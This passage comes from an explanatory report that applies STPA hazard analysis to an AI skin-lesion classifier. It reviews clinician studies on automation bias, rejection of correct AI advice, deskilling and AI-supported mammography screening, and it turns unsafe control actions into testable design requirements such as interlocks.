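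To find out which cause applies, the team can ask clinicians what they would have done with ten more minutes. If they would have taken a biopsy, the schedule is the likely cause. If they would still have discharged the patient, the team asks what convinced them. Several causes can operate at once, and only studies of clinicians can show how common each one is.

Algorithm aversion can lead to the same unsafe discharge when the classifier has correctly returned "melanoma". It also has several causes:

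- **Recent false alarms.** The last few lesions that the classifier flagged turned out to be harmless. Phillips and colleagues suggest a similar reason why truck drivers ignore diversion signs, which have been wrong before.
- **An earlier conclusion.** The dermatologist has already decided that the mole is harmless, and the label isn't striking enough to make her reconsider.
- **Suspicion of the source.** She believes that the supplier has set the classifier to flag almost anything, to protect itself from lawsuits.
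- **A conflicting goal.** She thinks the label may well be right, but the clinic has criticised her for taking too many biopsies.

The last of these is hardly aversion, since she may trust the software completely. Training her to trust it more would be useless, and the clinic would have to change its target instead. The team should also allow for a dermatologist who overrules the label for a good clinical reason and turns out to be wrong. Her decision still led to the hazard, so it belongs in the analysis, but the cause is the evidence she had rather than her attitude to algorithms.

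### Causes inside the classifier

The team has to explain why the software would show "benign" for a melanoma, whether they drew the classifier as a controller or as feedback. They can use the general controller model from Thomas's procedure, which is meant for machines as well as people.

| Part of the controller | What it is in the classifier | How it can lead to a wrong "benign" |
|---|---|---|
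| Responsibility | Return one of two labels for every photograph | It cannot return "neither" or "don't know" |
| Process model | The patterns in the network's weights, and the score for this photograph | Few of the training pictures showed melanomas like this one |
| Updating | A new score for each photograph; new weights only when the supplier retrains the network | A pathology report that contradicts the label changes nothing |
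| Decision rule | A threshold that turns the score into a label | The melanoma's score falls just short of the threshold |
| Inputs | The photograph | The software has no field for the patient's remark that the mole has grown |

The process model row is hard to fill in for a learned classifier. Harrington points out that designers can program a technical controller's process model directly, while people build theirs from training and experience. A learned classifier falls between the two, because its designers chose the training pictures but did not write the resulting rules. Its weights stand in for general knowledge of what melanomas look like, and its score for a belief about this lesion. Strictly, both reflect how photographs resemble other photographs that somebody has labelled. If the people who prepared the training data marked some moles "benign" only because nobody had ever biopsied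 them, the network may have learned to repeat their mistakes.

The threshold is easier to examine because the supplier chose it. In the accident, the classifier gave "benign" a score of 91%, which leaves 9% for "melanoma" if the two add up to 100%. That score is labelled "benign" if the threshold for "melanoma" is 50%, but would have been labelled "melanoma" if the threshold were 5%. The lower threshold would catch more cancers but also flag more harmless moles, and those false alarms are one of the causes of algorithm aversion listed above. The choice of threshold therefore belongs in the scenarios about the dermatologist's trust as well as those about the software.

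A classifier can miss a large share of cancers in patients who are rare in its training data and still have high overall sensitivity. Suppose the supplier tests it on 500 melanomas, ten of them in patients with dark skin, and it misses five of those ten and five of the other 490. Its overall sensitivity is 98%, which meets the specification, but its sensitivity for patients with dark skin is 50%. If the dermatologist has been told only the overall figure, her reliance on the label will be least justified for these patients. A complete scenario has to include both the gap in the training data and her mistaken belief about the classifier's accuracy, because a clinic that can't retrain the network can still correct the belief.

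Rismani and colleagues value STPA partly because its losses can involve anything stakeholders care about, not only physical harm. A clinic could therefore list unequal care as a separate loss and trace scenarios like this one to it.

### The 22 scenarios of the dermoscopy study

Hagiwara and colleagues identified 22 loss scenarios for their 12 UCAs. Their main text gives an example in which an explanation is technically correct but doesn't fit the clinician's mental model, so she misinterprets it and may reach a wrong diagnosis. The full list is in an appendix. They sort the causes into four groups:

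- algorithmic limitations
- system resource constraints
- gaps in the design of the screen
- clinicians' trust

The study gives priority to the screen and to trust because these affect the interaction most directly. This suits its aim of producing design guidelines. But "clinicians' trust", like "automation bias", can cover errors with different causes. It might include both a dermatologist who is short of time and one who has misread a heat map, and a reminder to verify the result would do little for either.

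Hagiwara and colleagues accept that no hazard analysis can guarantee absolute completeness, but write in the same sentence that their structured reasoning ensures the scenarios "cover the full space of human-AI interaction failures" relevant to the workflow. Taken literally, the two statements contradict each other. They would be consistent if the second meant that the scenarios cover every type of cause, though not every individual cause. Thomas's four classes provide a way to test that weaker claim.

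The guide words in the article by Hagiwara and colleagues don't cover what happens to a correct action after the controller issues it. They are failures of the controller, an inadequate control algorithm, unsafe control input and an inadequate process model. All four concern the controller or what reaches it, including missing feedback. Hagiwara and colleagues introduce the list with "such as" and also mention external disturbances, so they may have considered more than they list.

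They could reply that a lost biopsy order falls outside their boundary because the control path and the controlled process do, but that would not justify leaving out either class entirely, since one of their own control actions is the clinician's request for clarification. The software might not register the click, which is an unsafe control path, or it might register the click but keep displaying the explanation for the previous patient, which is unsafe process behaviour. Both are failures of interaction between clinician and AI by any definition, though the group on system resources may include something similar.

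The number of scenarios is also evidence against the claim. Four classes for each of 12 UCAs make 48 broad scenarios, before anyone refines them into specific causes. If each of the 22 scenarios in the analysis belongs to one UCA and one class, at least 26 of the 48 have no specific scenario. A single scenario can explain several UCAs, so there may be fewer gaps. Anyone reusing the analysis can find the gaps by sorting the scenarios in the appendix into a grid of 12 rows and four columns, and can then fill each empty cell with a scenario or a reason for having none.

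## Checking the scenarios against studies of clinicians using AI

STPA doesn't assign probabilities to loss scenarios, so the team can't tell from a full grid of them where to start. A dermatologist who defers to a wrong label has the same priority as an order form that resets to "discharge". Experiments with clinicians can supply some of the missing information for the scenarios about reliance.

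The team needs to know how often clinicians who would have been right alone follow wrong AI advice, and how often clinicians who would have been wrong alone ignore correct advice. Average accuracy, which most studies report first, is of limited use here because it can improve with AI even if a patient is harmed every month in one scenario. A study can measure the two rates only if it establishes what the clinicians would have decided without AI, and several well-known studies don't establish this.

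### When the advice is wrong

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. Each physician answered 16 written questions alone, and after each answer saw CORA's response and could revise their own. CORA is a language-model system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with CORA. But in the 48 decisions where the physician was initially right and CORA was wrong, the physician gave up the correct answer 17 times (35%).

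In the same counts, physicians' first answers were wrong more often when CORA was wrong, which is a problem for anyone who relies on the clinician to catch the software's errors. CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, and the physician's first answer was also wrong in 44 of those (48%), compared with 27% when CORA was right. Questions that were difficult for one tended to be difficult for the other. This fits the scenario of the melanoma with almost no pigment, which the classifier and the dermatologist both misjudge as harmless for much the same reason.

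A randomised trial from the summer of 2025, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested whether training protects against wrong advice. Its 44 physicians in Pakistan had all taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. If the planted errors affected only the cases that contained them, they lowered scores on those cases by about 28 points.

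The trial supports the scenario in which a trained clinician follows bad advice, but it probably overstates the harm. Both groups had AI, so a physician who ignored ChatGPT on the flawed cases would still have scored below a colleague who received correct advice on them. Because no group worked without AI, the trial can't show how much of the difference came from automation bias and how much from the absence of useful help.

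The best-known earlier experiment, by Dratsch and colleagues in 2023, has the same gap but found a much larger effect. As *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were always correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The opening run of correct suggestions resembles the scenario in which the dermatologist learns to trust the classifier from easy cases. But every radiologist had the same opening run, so we can't tell from the experiment how much it contributed to the effect.

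Wrong advice can also cause needless worry and procedures. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings unremarkable without AI, but only 7 of 30 when the AI had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there. Very experienced readers rated the same number unremarkable either way. Experience gave less protection in the mammography experiment, so a clinic shouldn't assume that wrong advice won't mislead its consultants.

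A randomised crossover trial in lung pathology found far less harm. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that the displayed prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations. Twelve observations, or about one for every ten wrong predictions, met the paper's strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error.

These rates are too far apart to average. The software was wrong in 2% of the pathology observations, 13% of the CORA decisions and 30% of the later mammograms. If rare errors always made clinicians complacent, the pathologists should have done worst, but they did best. The tasks differ too much for this to refute the scenario, but it weakens the simple version in which reliable software inevitably stops people checking. A clinic that wants a rate for its own analysis would need to measure it on its own kind of cases.

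Harm may also build up without any change in the diagnosis. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked radiology residents why they had revised their mammogram readings after seeing AI output. When they changed the category, their reasons varied and included having overlooked a finding. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their first judgement. This is some evidence for the scenario in Step 4 of the clinic's analysis in which a label ends the dermatologist's doubt. An experiment that records only final diagnoses would miss this effect.

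### When the advice is right and the clinician rejects it

Rejecting correct advice gets less attention than automation bias, but it was about as common among the dermatology physicians. In 171 decisions, the physicians were initially wrong and CORA was right, and in 61 of these (36%) they didn't adopt CORA's correct answer.

Radiologists reading chest X-rays showed a similar tendency. At the *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School described a randomised study of 227 radiologists. The software alone outperformed 78% of them on a standard measure of accuracy, but giving them its output did not improve their performance on average. His team attributed this to "automation neglect", meaning the radiologists gave the output less weight than it deserved.

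A trial of language-model advice had a similar result. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), Goh and colleagues found that physicians who could use GPT-4 showed no statistically significant improvement in diagnostic reasoning over those with only the usual reference sources, although GPT-4 did well on its own.

A physician who can't tell which of the model's answers are correct is bound to reject some correct ones along with the wrong ones. Assisted physicians can therefore score lower than the model without being averse to algorithms. The difference between the two average scores doesn't show whether they rejected correct answers for this reason or for one of the causes listed in step 4.

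A rough calculation can show how much rejection could matter in dermatology. It uses a hypothetical thousand urgent referrals that include 60 cancers, a classifier with a sensitivity of 98%, and a dermatologist who, working alone, would catch 88.5% of cancers, as those in the DERM hospital study did. It also uses the two rates from the CORA experiment and assumes for now that the dermatologist's errors and the classifier's are independent.

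| | Wrong "benign" accepted | Correct "melanoma" rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers that one of them would get wrong | 1.2, missed by the classifier | 6.9, missed by the dermatologist |
| Of these, cancers the other would get right | 1.1 | 6.8 |
| Share in which she ends up with the wrong answer | 35% | 36% |
| Cancers missed per thousand referrals | 0.4 | 2.4 |

On these assumptions, rejecting correct advice causes six times as many missed cancers as accepting wrong advice. If the classifier and the dermatologist tend to miss the same lesions, both numbers fall, but rejecting correct advice still causes more missed cancers. The result depends on the classifier being more sensitive than the dermatologist. For a patient group in which it misses half the melanomas, accepting its "benign" labels would be more dangerous. The calculation also leaves out the biopsies of harmless lesions that she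 would order if she accepted every "melanoma" label. The borrowed rates come from written questions, so a team should use the result only to decide what to investigate first. It is still a good reason to distrust any safety measure that only makes clinicians more sceptical.

### Before or after the clinician's own reading

Step 3 produced a rule that the classifier should not show its result until the dermatologist has recorded her own judgement. The rule assumes that seeing the result first is harmful, but the evidence for this is mixed.

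*From Tool to Teammate* describes a randomised trial that compared the two orders. One group of physicians used a customised version of ChatGPT from the start of each case. Another group worked alone with conventional resources, then consulted ChatGPT and had to keep or revise their answers. *AI Consilium* reports that physicians in both groups diagnosed better than those with conventional resources only, so seeing the AI first did not cancel its benefit on average. But the scenario concerns cases in which the AI is wrong, and an average over all cases can hide what happens in those.

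The AI's opinion in the second group wasn't fully independent, because physicians pasted their own answers into the system along with the case. Another study, *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), addresses this risk. If a clinician tells a language model that a lesion looks harmless, it may repeat her opinion more confidently. An image classifier that receives only the photograph doesn't have this problem. A clinic that replaces the classifier with a conversational system would need to add a scenario in which the dermatologist gives the AI her mistaken opinion and the AI appears to confirm it.

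Sleep medicine provides better support for the rule. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) had experts mark brief awakenings in overnight recordings, with AI available either from the start or as a later quality check. The experts improved on the AI's own counts about four times as much with the later check, which also reduced systematic undercounting by around 24 percentage points. Participants still tended to prefer having the AI from the start, because it made the work more efficient and gave them confidence. A clinic that introduces the later check should therefore expect staff to look for ways around it.

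Recording a judgement first doesn't solve the problem on its own, since all the dermatology physicians who abandoned correct answers for CORA's had already written their own down. Second reading does give the clinic a record of the disagreement, which is why someone can review the 17 reversals in that experiment. In concurrent reading, there would be no first answers to compare, and the same mistakes would look like ordinary diagnoses.

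### Whether explanations help

In the accident described at the start, a heat map made a wrong label more convincing. In the most relevant experiment on visual explanations, Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians written cases with AI recommendations, some of them systematically biased. *AI Consilium* reports that the biased recommendations reduced diagnostic accuracy and that visual explanations didn't eliminate the effect. This counts against heat maps as a safeguard, but it doesn't establish that the explanations made matters worse, as the heat map does in the clinic's scenario.

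The evidence on CORA's citations comes closer to that claim. Physicians judged for each answer whether at least one cited source supported it. When CORA was wrong, they kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 decisions if they saw no support, but in only 8 of 23 if they did. Apparent support also helped when CORA was right, raising the share of correct advice they adopted from 34% to 77%. Chanda and colleagues conclude that the same signal promotes both good and bad reliance.

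But they didn't assign the citations at random. A wrong answer that is nearly right will come with sources that seem to fit it, and it might have persuaded the physicians without them. An experiment that showed physicians the same wrong answers with and without citations could test whether the citations themselves increased trust. The figures are strong evidence that apparent support and misplaced trust occur together, but weaker evidence that one causes the other.

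Written reasoning appears more promising, although the details are less encouraging than the main result. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases. The researchers randomly assigned them to work without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those given only a diagnosis.

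| What the radiologists saw | GPT-4's own accuracy | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 25% to 31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, most likely first | 65% for the first on the list | 63% to 80% |
| A diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 30% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors. The last column doesn't support this, since the radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as without it. Part of the benefit may come from GPT-4 being right more often when it reasoned step by step. The reasoning still had an advantage after adjusting for GPT-4's correctness, but the advantage disappeared when the analysis included only cases where all three outputs were equally right or wrong. That analysis also excluded cases in which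 the AI's help could have mattered most.

The list of five diagnoses did worst, which is surprising because doctors often use such lists to avoid settling on one too early. But there were only 20 cases, and GPT-4 gave at most seven wrong diagnoses in any of the three formats, so one unusually convincing wrong diagnosis could account for much of the difference.

A signal about reliability may help clinicians more than an explanation. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training evaluated six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light with a numerical rating averaged from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest. The result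 supports the idea that clinicians follow wrong advice partly because nothing on the screen distinguishes it from good advice.

The traffic light would catch errors less easily in a clinic than it did in the study. The researchers inserted the errors, and other models can probably spot inserted errors more easily than ones they tend to make themselves. If every model classifies a particular melanoma as benign, the light will be green, and the dermatologist will mistake it for independent reassurance.

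### What happens to unaided skill

The scenarios so far concern a dermatologist looking at the AI's output. She might also lose some of her own ability by using it, and then miss a melanoma when the classifier is out of service. The main evidence on this comes from colonoscopy, in which software marks possible polyps on the video while a doctor examines the bowel.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. The software was then on some days and off on others. The researchers compared only examinations done without AI, 795 from the three months before its introduction and 648 from the three months after. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into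 cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

The study was observational, and much else changed at the same time. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London, who points out that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382 including those with AI. Fatigue or haste alone could have led doctors to find fewer adenomas. Osmani also doubts that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose real skill in three months. Budzyń and colleagues list the workload among their limitations. Poland had suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, who may have differed from earlier patients.

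One of their supplementary results strengthens the objection. After the software was introduced, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients examined with it switched on, also below the original 28.4%. A change in patients or workload would explain both declines, but a loss of unaided skill can't easily explain a lower rate with the AI running. The difference could be chance, but it makes the fall to 22.4% harder to attribute to AI exposure alone.

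In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted examinations with at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
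| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group got significantly worse after the AI was gone. The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had it, and the experienced ones gained nothing. This trial wasn't randomised either, and some of the less experienced doctors did few examinations in the last phase. They also had up to two years to improve through ordinary practice, which could have hidden a loss.

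The two studies can both be right, because they examined different situations. The Polish doctors alternated between days with and without AI, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. If so, "skill loss" is the wrong name for the scenario. A doctor who is used to waiting for a marker may search less actively on a day without one, although she could still search as well as before. In a letter published under the same title as the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose a related distinction between automation bias and "skill reallocation", in which clinicians practise less of what the tool does reliably and focus on other tasks. In reply, Budzyń and two co-authors called their work hypothesis-generating.

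The scenario is plausible for the dermatologist, but nobody has shown that it carries over from searching a moving video to judging a mole. The clinic could easily check by having her read a set of photographs without the classifier once or twice a year.

### A combined system that did well

Most of these experiments lasted a few hours and used prepared cases. The Swedish MASAI trial tested AI in routine breast cancer screening, with 105,934 women and two years of follow-up for cancers that screening had missed. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports the trial's final results.

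In the control group, two radiologists read each woman's mammograms without AI. In the other group, software first gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also helped the radiologists with detection.

| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers diagnosed between screening rounds, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
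| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group also had fewer of the more dangerous cancers between rounds, including 75 invasive ones compared with 89. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that radiologists had 44% less reading to do. The trial ruled out an increase of more than 20% in cancers between rounds, the limit the researchers had set in advance. It didn't prove that AI reduces these cancers, since the true rate could be anywhere from 35% lower to 18% higher. The improvement in sensitivity was statistically significant.

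This system did very well, even though laboratory studies suggest that clinicians readily follow wrong advice. The trial compared whole workflows, so it can't isolate a cause, but the control structure suggests several possible ones.

The software could never close a case on its own. A wrong low score meant that one radiologist read the examination instead of two, whereas a wrong "benign" from DERM can send a patient home. Radiologists may still have read less carefully when they saw a low score, which the trial didn't measure. Any cancers missed for that reason were fewer than the additional cancers found elsewhere.

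The score also directed the second radiologist to the examinations where another opinion was most likely to matter. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a retrospective study of Norwegian screening data, included the software version used in MASAI. That version gave the top score to 87.1% of screen-detected cancers and 45.0% of those diagnosed between screening rounds. If it performed similarly in Sweden, two radiologists read the images of most women with a detectable cancer.

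This arrangement also offers some protection against algorithm aversion. A high score brings in a colleague even if the radiologist thinks the software is useless. But in the dermatologist's clinic, a correct "melanoma" label has no effect unless she believes it.

A second Swedish trial suggests that the timing of the AI result was not decisive. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI's result. If the software's score was high enough, the case went to a joint discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it. This also did better than conventional reading. The order of reading differed between the two trials, but in both the software's output could lead to more human review and could not remove it entirely.

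The result doesn't transfer directly to a clinic with one dermatologist. Sweden already assigned two radiologists to each woman screened, so the software could reassign existing staff. Sweden also had a way to identify missed cancers later, which the clinic lacks.

### The scenarios ranked by evidence

The table has separate ratings for whether a scenario happens at all and how well its frequency or cause is known. It covers only scenarios that researchers have studied. None of these experiments tested a lost biopsy order or a patient who stays away after seeing "benign" on the screen, but that is no reason to rank those scenarios lower.

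| Scenario | Main evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| The clinician gives up a correct judgement for wrong advice | 17 of 48 decisions in Chanda and colleagues; large effects in Dratsch and colleagues; about one harmful adoption per ten AI errors in lung pathology | Strong that it happens, weak on how often it would in a given clinic |
| A run of correct results teaches the clinician to stop checking | The opening run in Dratsch and colleagues, with no comparison group | Weak |
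| The clinician rejects correct advice | 61 of 171 decisions in Chanda and colleagues; no average gain among 227 radiologists; no significant gain from GPT-4 in Goh and colleagues | Strong that it happens, weak on the reasons |
| Seeing the result first weakens the clinician's own reading | Better results from a later check in sleep medicine; a benefit from both orders in *From Tool to Teammate* | Mixed |
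| An explanation makes a wrong result more convincing | Visual explanations did not remove the harm in Jabbour and colleagues; apparent support from citations went with 15 of 23 correct answers abandoned | Moderate that explanations fail to protect, weak that heat maps add harm |
| Regular use of AI reduces unaided performance | A fall from 28.4% to 22.4% in Budzyń and colleagues; no lasting loss in Pedersen and colleagues | Weak and disputed |
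| AI that directs extra human checking improves the whole system | Higher sensitivity with equal specificity in Gommers and colleagues | Strong for the result in breast screening, weak on which part of the workflow caused it |

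## Writing safety constraints and turning them into design

In the experiments, clinicians followed wrong advice and rejected correct advice, and some did so despite training. The clinic therefore has to build its safety constraints into how its software, staff and procedures work. These constraints are useful only if someone can tell when the system violates them.

### From an unsafe action to something testable

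As with hazards, Leveson and Thomas turn each unsafe control action (UCA) into a constraint by inverting it. If it is unsafe for an aircraft's automatic brake to act during a normal takeoff, the constraint is that the brake must not act then. Each constraint keeps its UCA's context and a link to that UCA. If the analysts don't yet know a limit, such as how many seconds after touchdown is too late, they write "to be determined" and supply the number during design. They also record a reason for each constraint, so that an engineer who wants to change it years later knows what it protects against.

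The handbook words constraints with "must" and requirements with "shall". To be testable, a requirement has to name a component, a condition that the component can detect and, where time matters, a limit. Three UCAs from the clinic's analysis show how easy or hard this can be:

| Unsafe control action | Constraint | Testable requirement |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier goes on showing "benign" for one mole when the dermatologist has moved on to another, which is a melanoma | The classifier must not show one mole's result while she examines another | When anyone takes or opens a new photograph, the software shall clear the previous result within one second |
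| The classifier shows a correct "melanoma" when the patient has already gone home | The classifier must show its result before the patient leaves | The software shall not accept a discharge while a result is pending |
| The dermatologist discharges the patient without a biopsy when the lesion is a melanoma | The dermatologist must not discharge a patient whose lesion is a melanoma | None that follows directly |

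A strict inversion of the first UCA would apply only when the other mole is a melanoma. The software can't detect that, so the constraint drops this condition and covers every mole, which has almost no downside. Dropping the equivalent condition from the last UCA would give "the dermatologist must not discharge anyone without a biopsy", and the clinic would have to biopsy every harmless mole it saw. When the team can't drop an unobservable condition, it has to use the loss scenarios to write constraints against the causes of the unsafe action.

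### One row from loss to test

The scenario below is one of the causes of a wrong discharge from step 4.

| Stage | Entry |
|---|---|
| Loss | L-A: a patient dies or suffers serious harm from a melanoma |
| Hazard | H-A: a patient with a melanoma leaves the clinic's care without a biopsy or a planned follow-up |
| Unsafe control action | The dermatologist discharges the patient without a biopsy when the lesion is a melanoma |
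| Scenario | She sees an irregular border but lets a "benign" label outweigh it |
| Constraint | A "benign" label must not be enough to discharge a patient whose lesion she found suspicious |
| Requirement A | The software shall hide the label, score and heat map until she has recorded "suspicious" or "not suspicious" for that lesion |
| Requirement B | After a "suspicious" reading, the software shall accept a discharge only when a second dermatologist has reviewed the lesion |
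| Design feature | A locked result panel, and a discharge button that stays inactive until the review is on record |
| Software test | Testers try to see the result or discharge the patient early by every route, including a reopened case, a second device and a lost connection. No attempt may succeed |
| Test with clinicians | Dermatologists assess photographs of confirmed melanomas, some with a planted "benign" label. The clinic counts how many "suspicious" readings end in a discharge |

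The CORA experiment showed that requirement A would not be enough on its own. It lets the software detect a disagreement, and requirement B then calls for a second review. A clinic with only one dermatologist could require a follow-up visit instead, if the visit came soon enough.

Engineers call the locked panel an interlock. Leveson's lecture slides, *Basic Design for Safety Principles*, describe a type called a sequencer, which ensures that one event happens before another. She advises designing interlocks so that the hazardous function stops if the interlock fails. So if the panel jams, the software should refuse discharges but still accept orders for biopsies. It should also tell the staff what has failed, because the locked panel may be hiding a correct diagnosis of melanoma.

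The software test can't show that the dermatologist looked at the lesion before she clicked, so a recorded "not suspicious" can be misleading. Leveson's textbook *Engineering a Safer World* describes a similar problem in an explosion at a US Air Force installation. An operator commanded a relief valve to open and saw the indicator light come on, but the light was wired to show only that the signal had reached the valve. The valve had stayed shut, and the operator, believing it was open, left the backup valve closed.

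The test with clinicians checks whether the lock serves its purpose. *The extended hollowed mind* proposes measures that would suit this test: how often people correct planted errors, how much time and effort they spend checking, and how good the evidence they consult is. The clinic should decide in advance what result it would accept. If none of 60 "suspicious" readings with a planted "benign" ended in a discharge, the true discharge rate for such cases could still be as high as about 5%, and higher if all 60 came from the same two dermatologists. The University of York's *Validation of safety requirements* also recommends simulations and interviews with the people involved, though not as the only method. In an interview, the clinic might learn, for example, that the nurse usually reads the result aloud.

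This row doesn't address a melanoma that both the dermatologist and the classifier mistake for a harmless mole. Leveson and Thomas say that designers must pass any scenario they can't eliminate or adequately control to the people who run the system. The clinic would need a separate row for this case, probably ending in a way to find and recall patients it has wrongly sent home.

### Constraints and exhortations

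In the dermoscopy study, no component can detect a violation of SC-1 (over-reliance) or SC-2 (algorithm aversion), and nothing happens when one occurs, so both constraints are only exhortations. *Engineering a Safer World* notes that engineers can't design human controllers, but they can design the procedures, feedback and surroundings in which people work.

All five of the study's system constraints can be replaced, at least in part, by something a clinic could enforce:

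| As written by Hagiwara and colleagues | An enforceable version for the clinic |
|---|---|
| SC-1: the clinician must not rely too heavily on the system | The software hides its result until she has recorded a reading |
| SC-2: the clinician must avoid algorithm aversion | The software accepts a discharge after a "melanoma" label only when a second dermatologist has reviewed the lesion |
| SC-3: explanations must be consistent and clear | The software shows a percentage only if the supplier has checked it against patient outcomes, and states what it is a percentage of |
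| SC-4: communication must be seamless and clear | If no result arrives within ten seconds, the screen says so and the case stays open |
| SC-5: the clinician's understanding must align with the outputs | The clinic gives her access only after she has correctly explained the label, score and heat map for ten sample cases |

The replacement constraints are narrower than the originals. A dermatologist can record a reading and still rely too heavily on the label that follows. But a tester can check each one, and the clinic can find out whether it reduces wrong discharges.

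*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* takes the same approach with a robot that holds patients in position for breast X-rays. Its analysis found that radiographers might trust the automation too much, approve a movement too early or misread the robot's state. Stefanakos and colleagues built safeguards against these problems into the design rather than relying on training alone. No single action by one user can start a movement or an exposure, and the X-ray stays locked until the patient's posture is stable, the robot's arms are still, the patient has agreed and the radiographer has confirmed.

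The robot's designers have an easier task than the clinic, because sensors can measure posture and movement but not a dermatologist's opinion. But two of the designers' four conditions are confirmations by people, who may give them out of habit. Stefanakos and colleagues have not yet tested the refined design, and they regard the requirements as a starting point for testing, not as proof of safety.

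### Ranking the remedies

Leveson's order of preference for safety measures is to eliminate the hazard, then make it less likely, then control it if it occurs, and finally limit the damage. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) ranks measures by how they work, as inherent, passive, active or procedural. A passive safeguard, such as a fence, protects just by being there, while an active one has to detect a danger and respond to it. A clinic that uses AI can rank its measures in a similar way, from changes that need no attention from anyone to those that need it every time.

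| Remedy | In the clinic | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the danger by design | Leave out a score that nobody has checked against patient outcomes. Make a reset order form return to "no decision", which keeps the case open | The supplier agreeing to the change |
| Make the unsafe action harder | Lock the result until she records a reading. Require a second review for some discharges | Staff not finding a way round it |
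| Improve feedback | Tell her which discharged patients later had a melanoma. Show the classifier's sensitivity for the patient's skin tone | Her noticing the information and reading it correctly |
| Train and instruct | Teach her what the score measures. Remind her to check the result | Her remembering under pressure, every time |

The clinic can't remove H-A, since the only sure way would be to biopsy everyone. *Engineering a Safer World* describes a similar problem with a mobile robot that services the heat-resistant tiles of the Space Shuttle and might tip over when it extends its arm. A very heavy base would prevent this, but the robot would then do more damage in a collision and be harder to push aside in an emergency. A single scenario is often easier to remove than a whole hazard. For example, the dermatologist in the accident couldn't have misread the 91% if the screen had shown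 no number.

Training comes last in the order, but it still has some value. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports three experiments in which participants classified fictitious tissue samples with help from a biased AI. Warnings could reduce how much of the AI's bias they adopted. But the physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course still did worse when their AI advice contained errors.

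A higher place in the order also doesn't guarantee a better result. Making people commit to a judgement before they see the AI's is a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts automatic acceptance. According to the research review in *AI Watchdog* (2026), forcing functions reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do in one-off decisions. But it also cites an experiment on psychiatric violence risk, with 373 participants, in which three forcing interventions all failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations. The interventions did worst with people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. The clinic should use the ranking to decide what to try first, then decide what to keep based on the test with clinicians.

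The review also suggests when better feedback is likely to work. Across five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task alone. A heat map probably doesn't meet this condition, because the dermatologist still has to judge the highlighted border herself. A photograph of the same mole from last year might meet it, since she could quickly see whether it had grown.

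### The six guidelines and the prototype

Hagiwara and colleagues built a prototype screen with features for each of their guidelines, G1 to G6. The last column applies the ranking above.

| Guideline | UCAs | Features of the prototype | Type of remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
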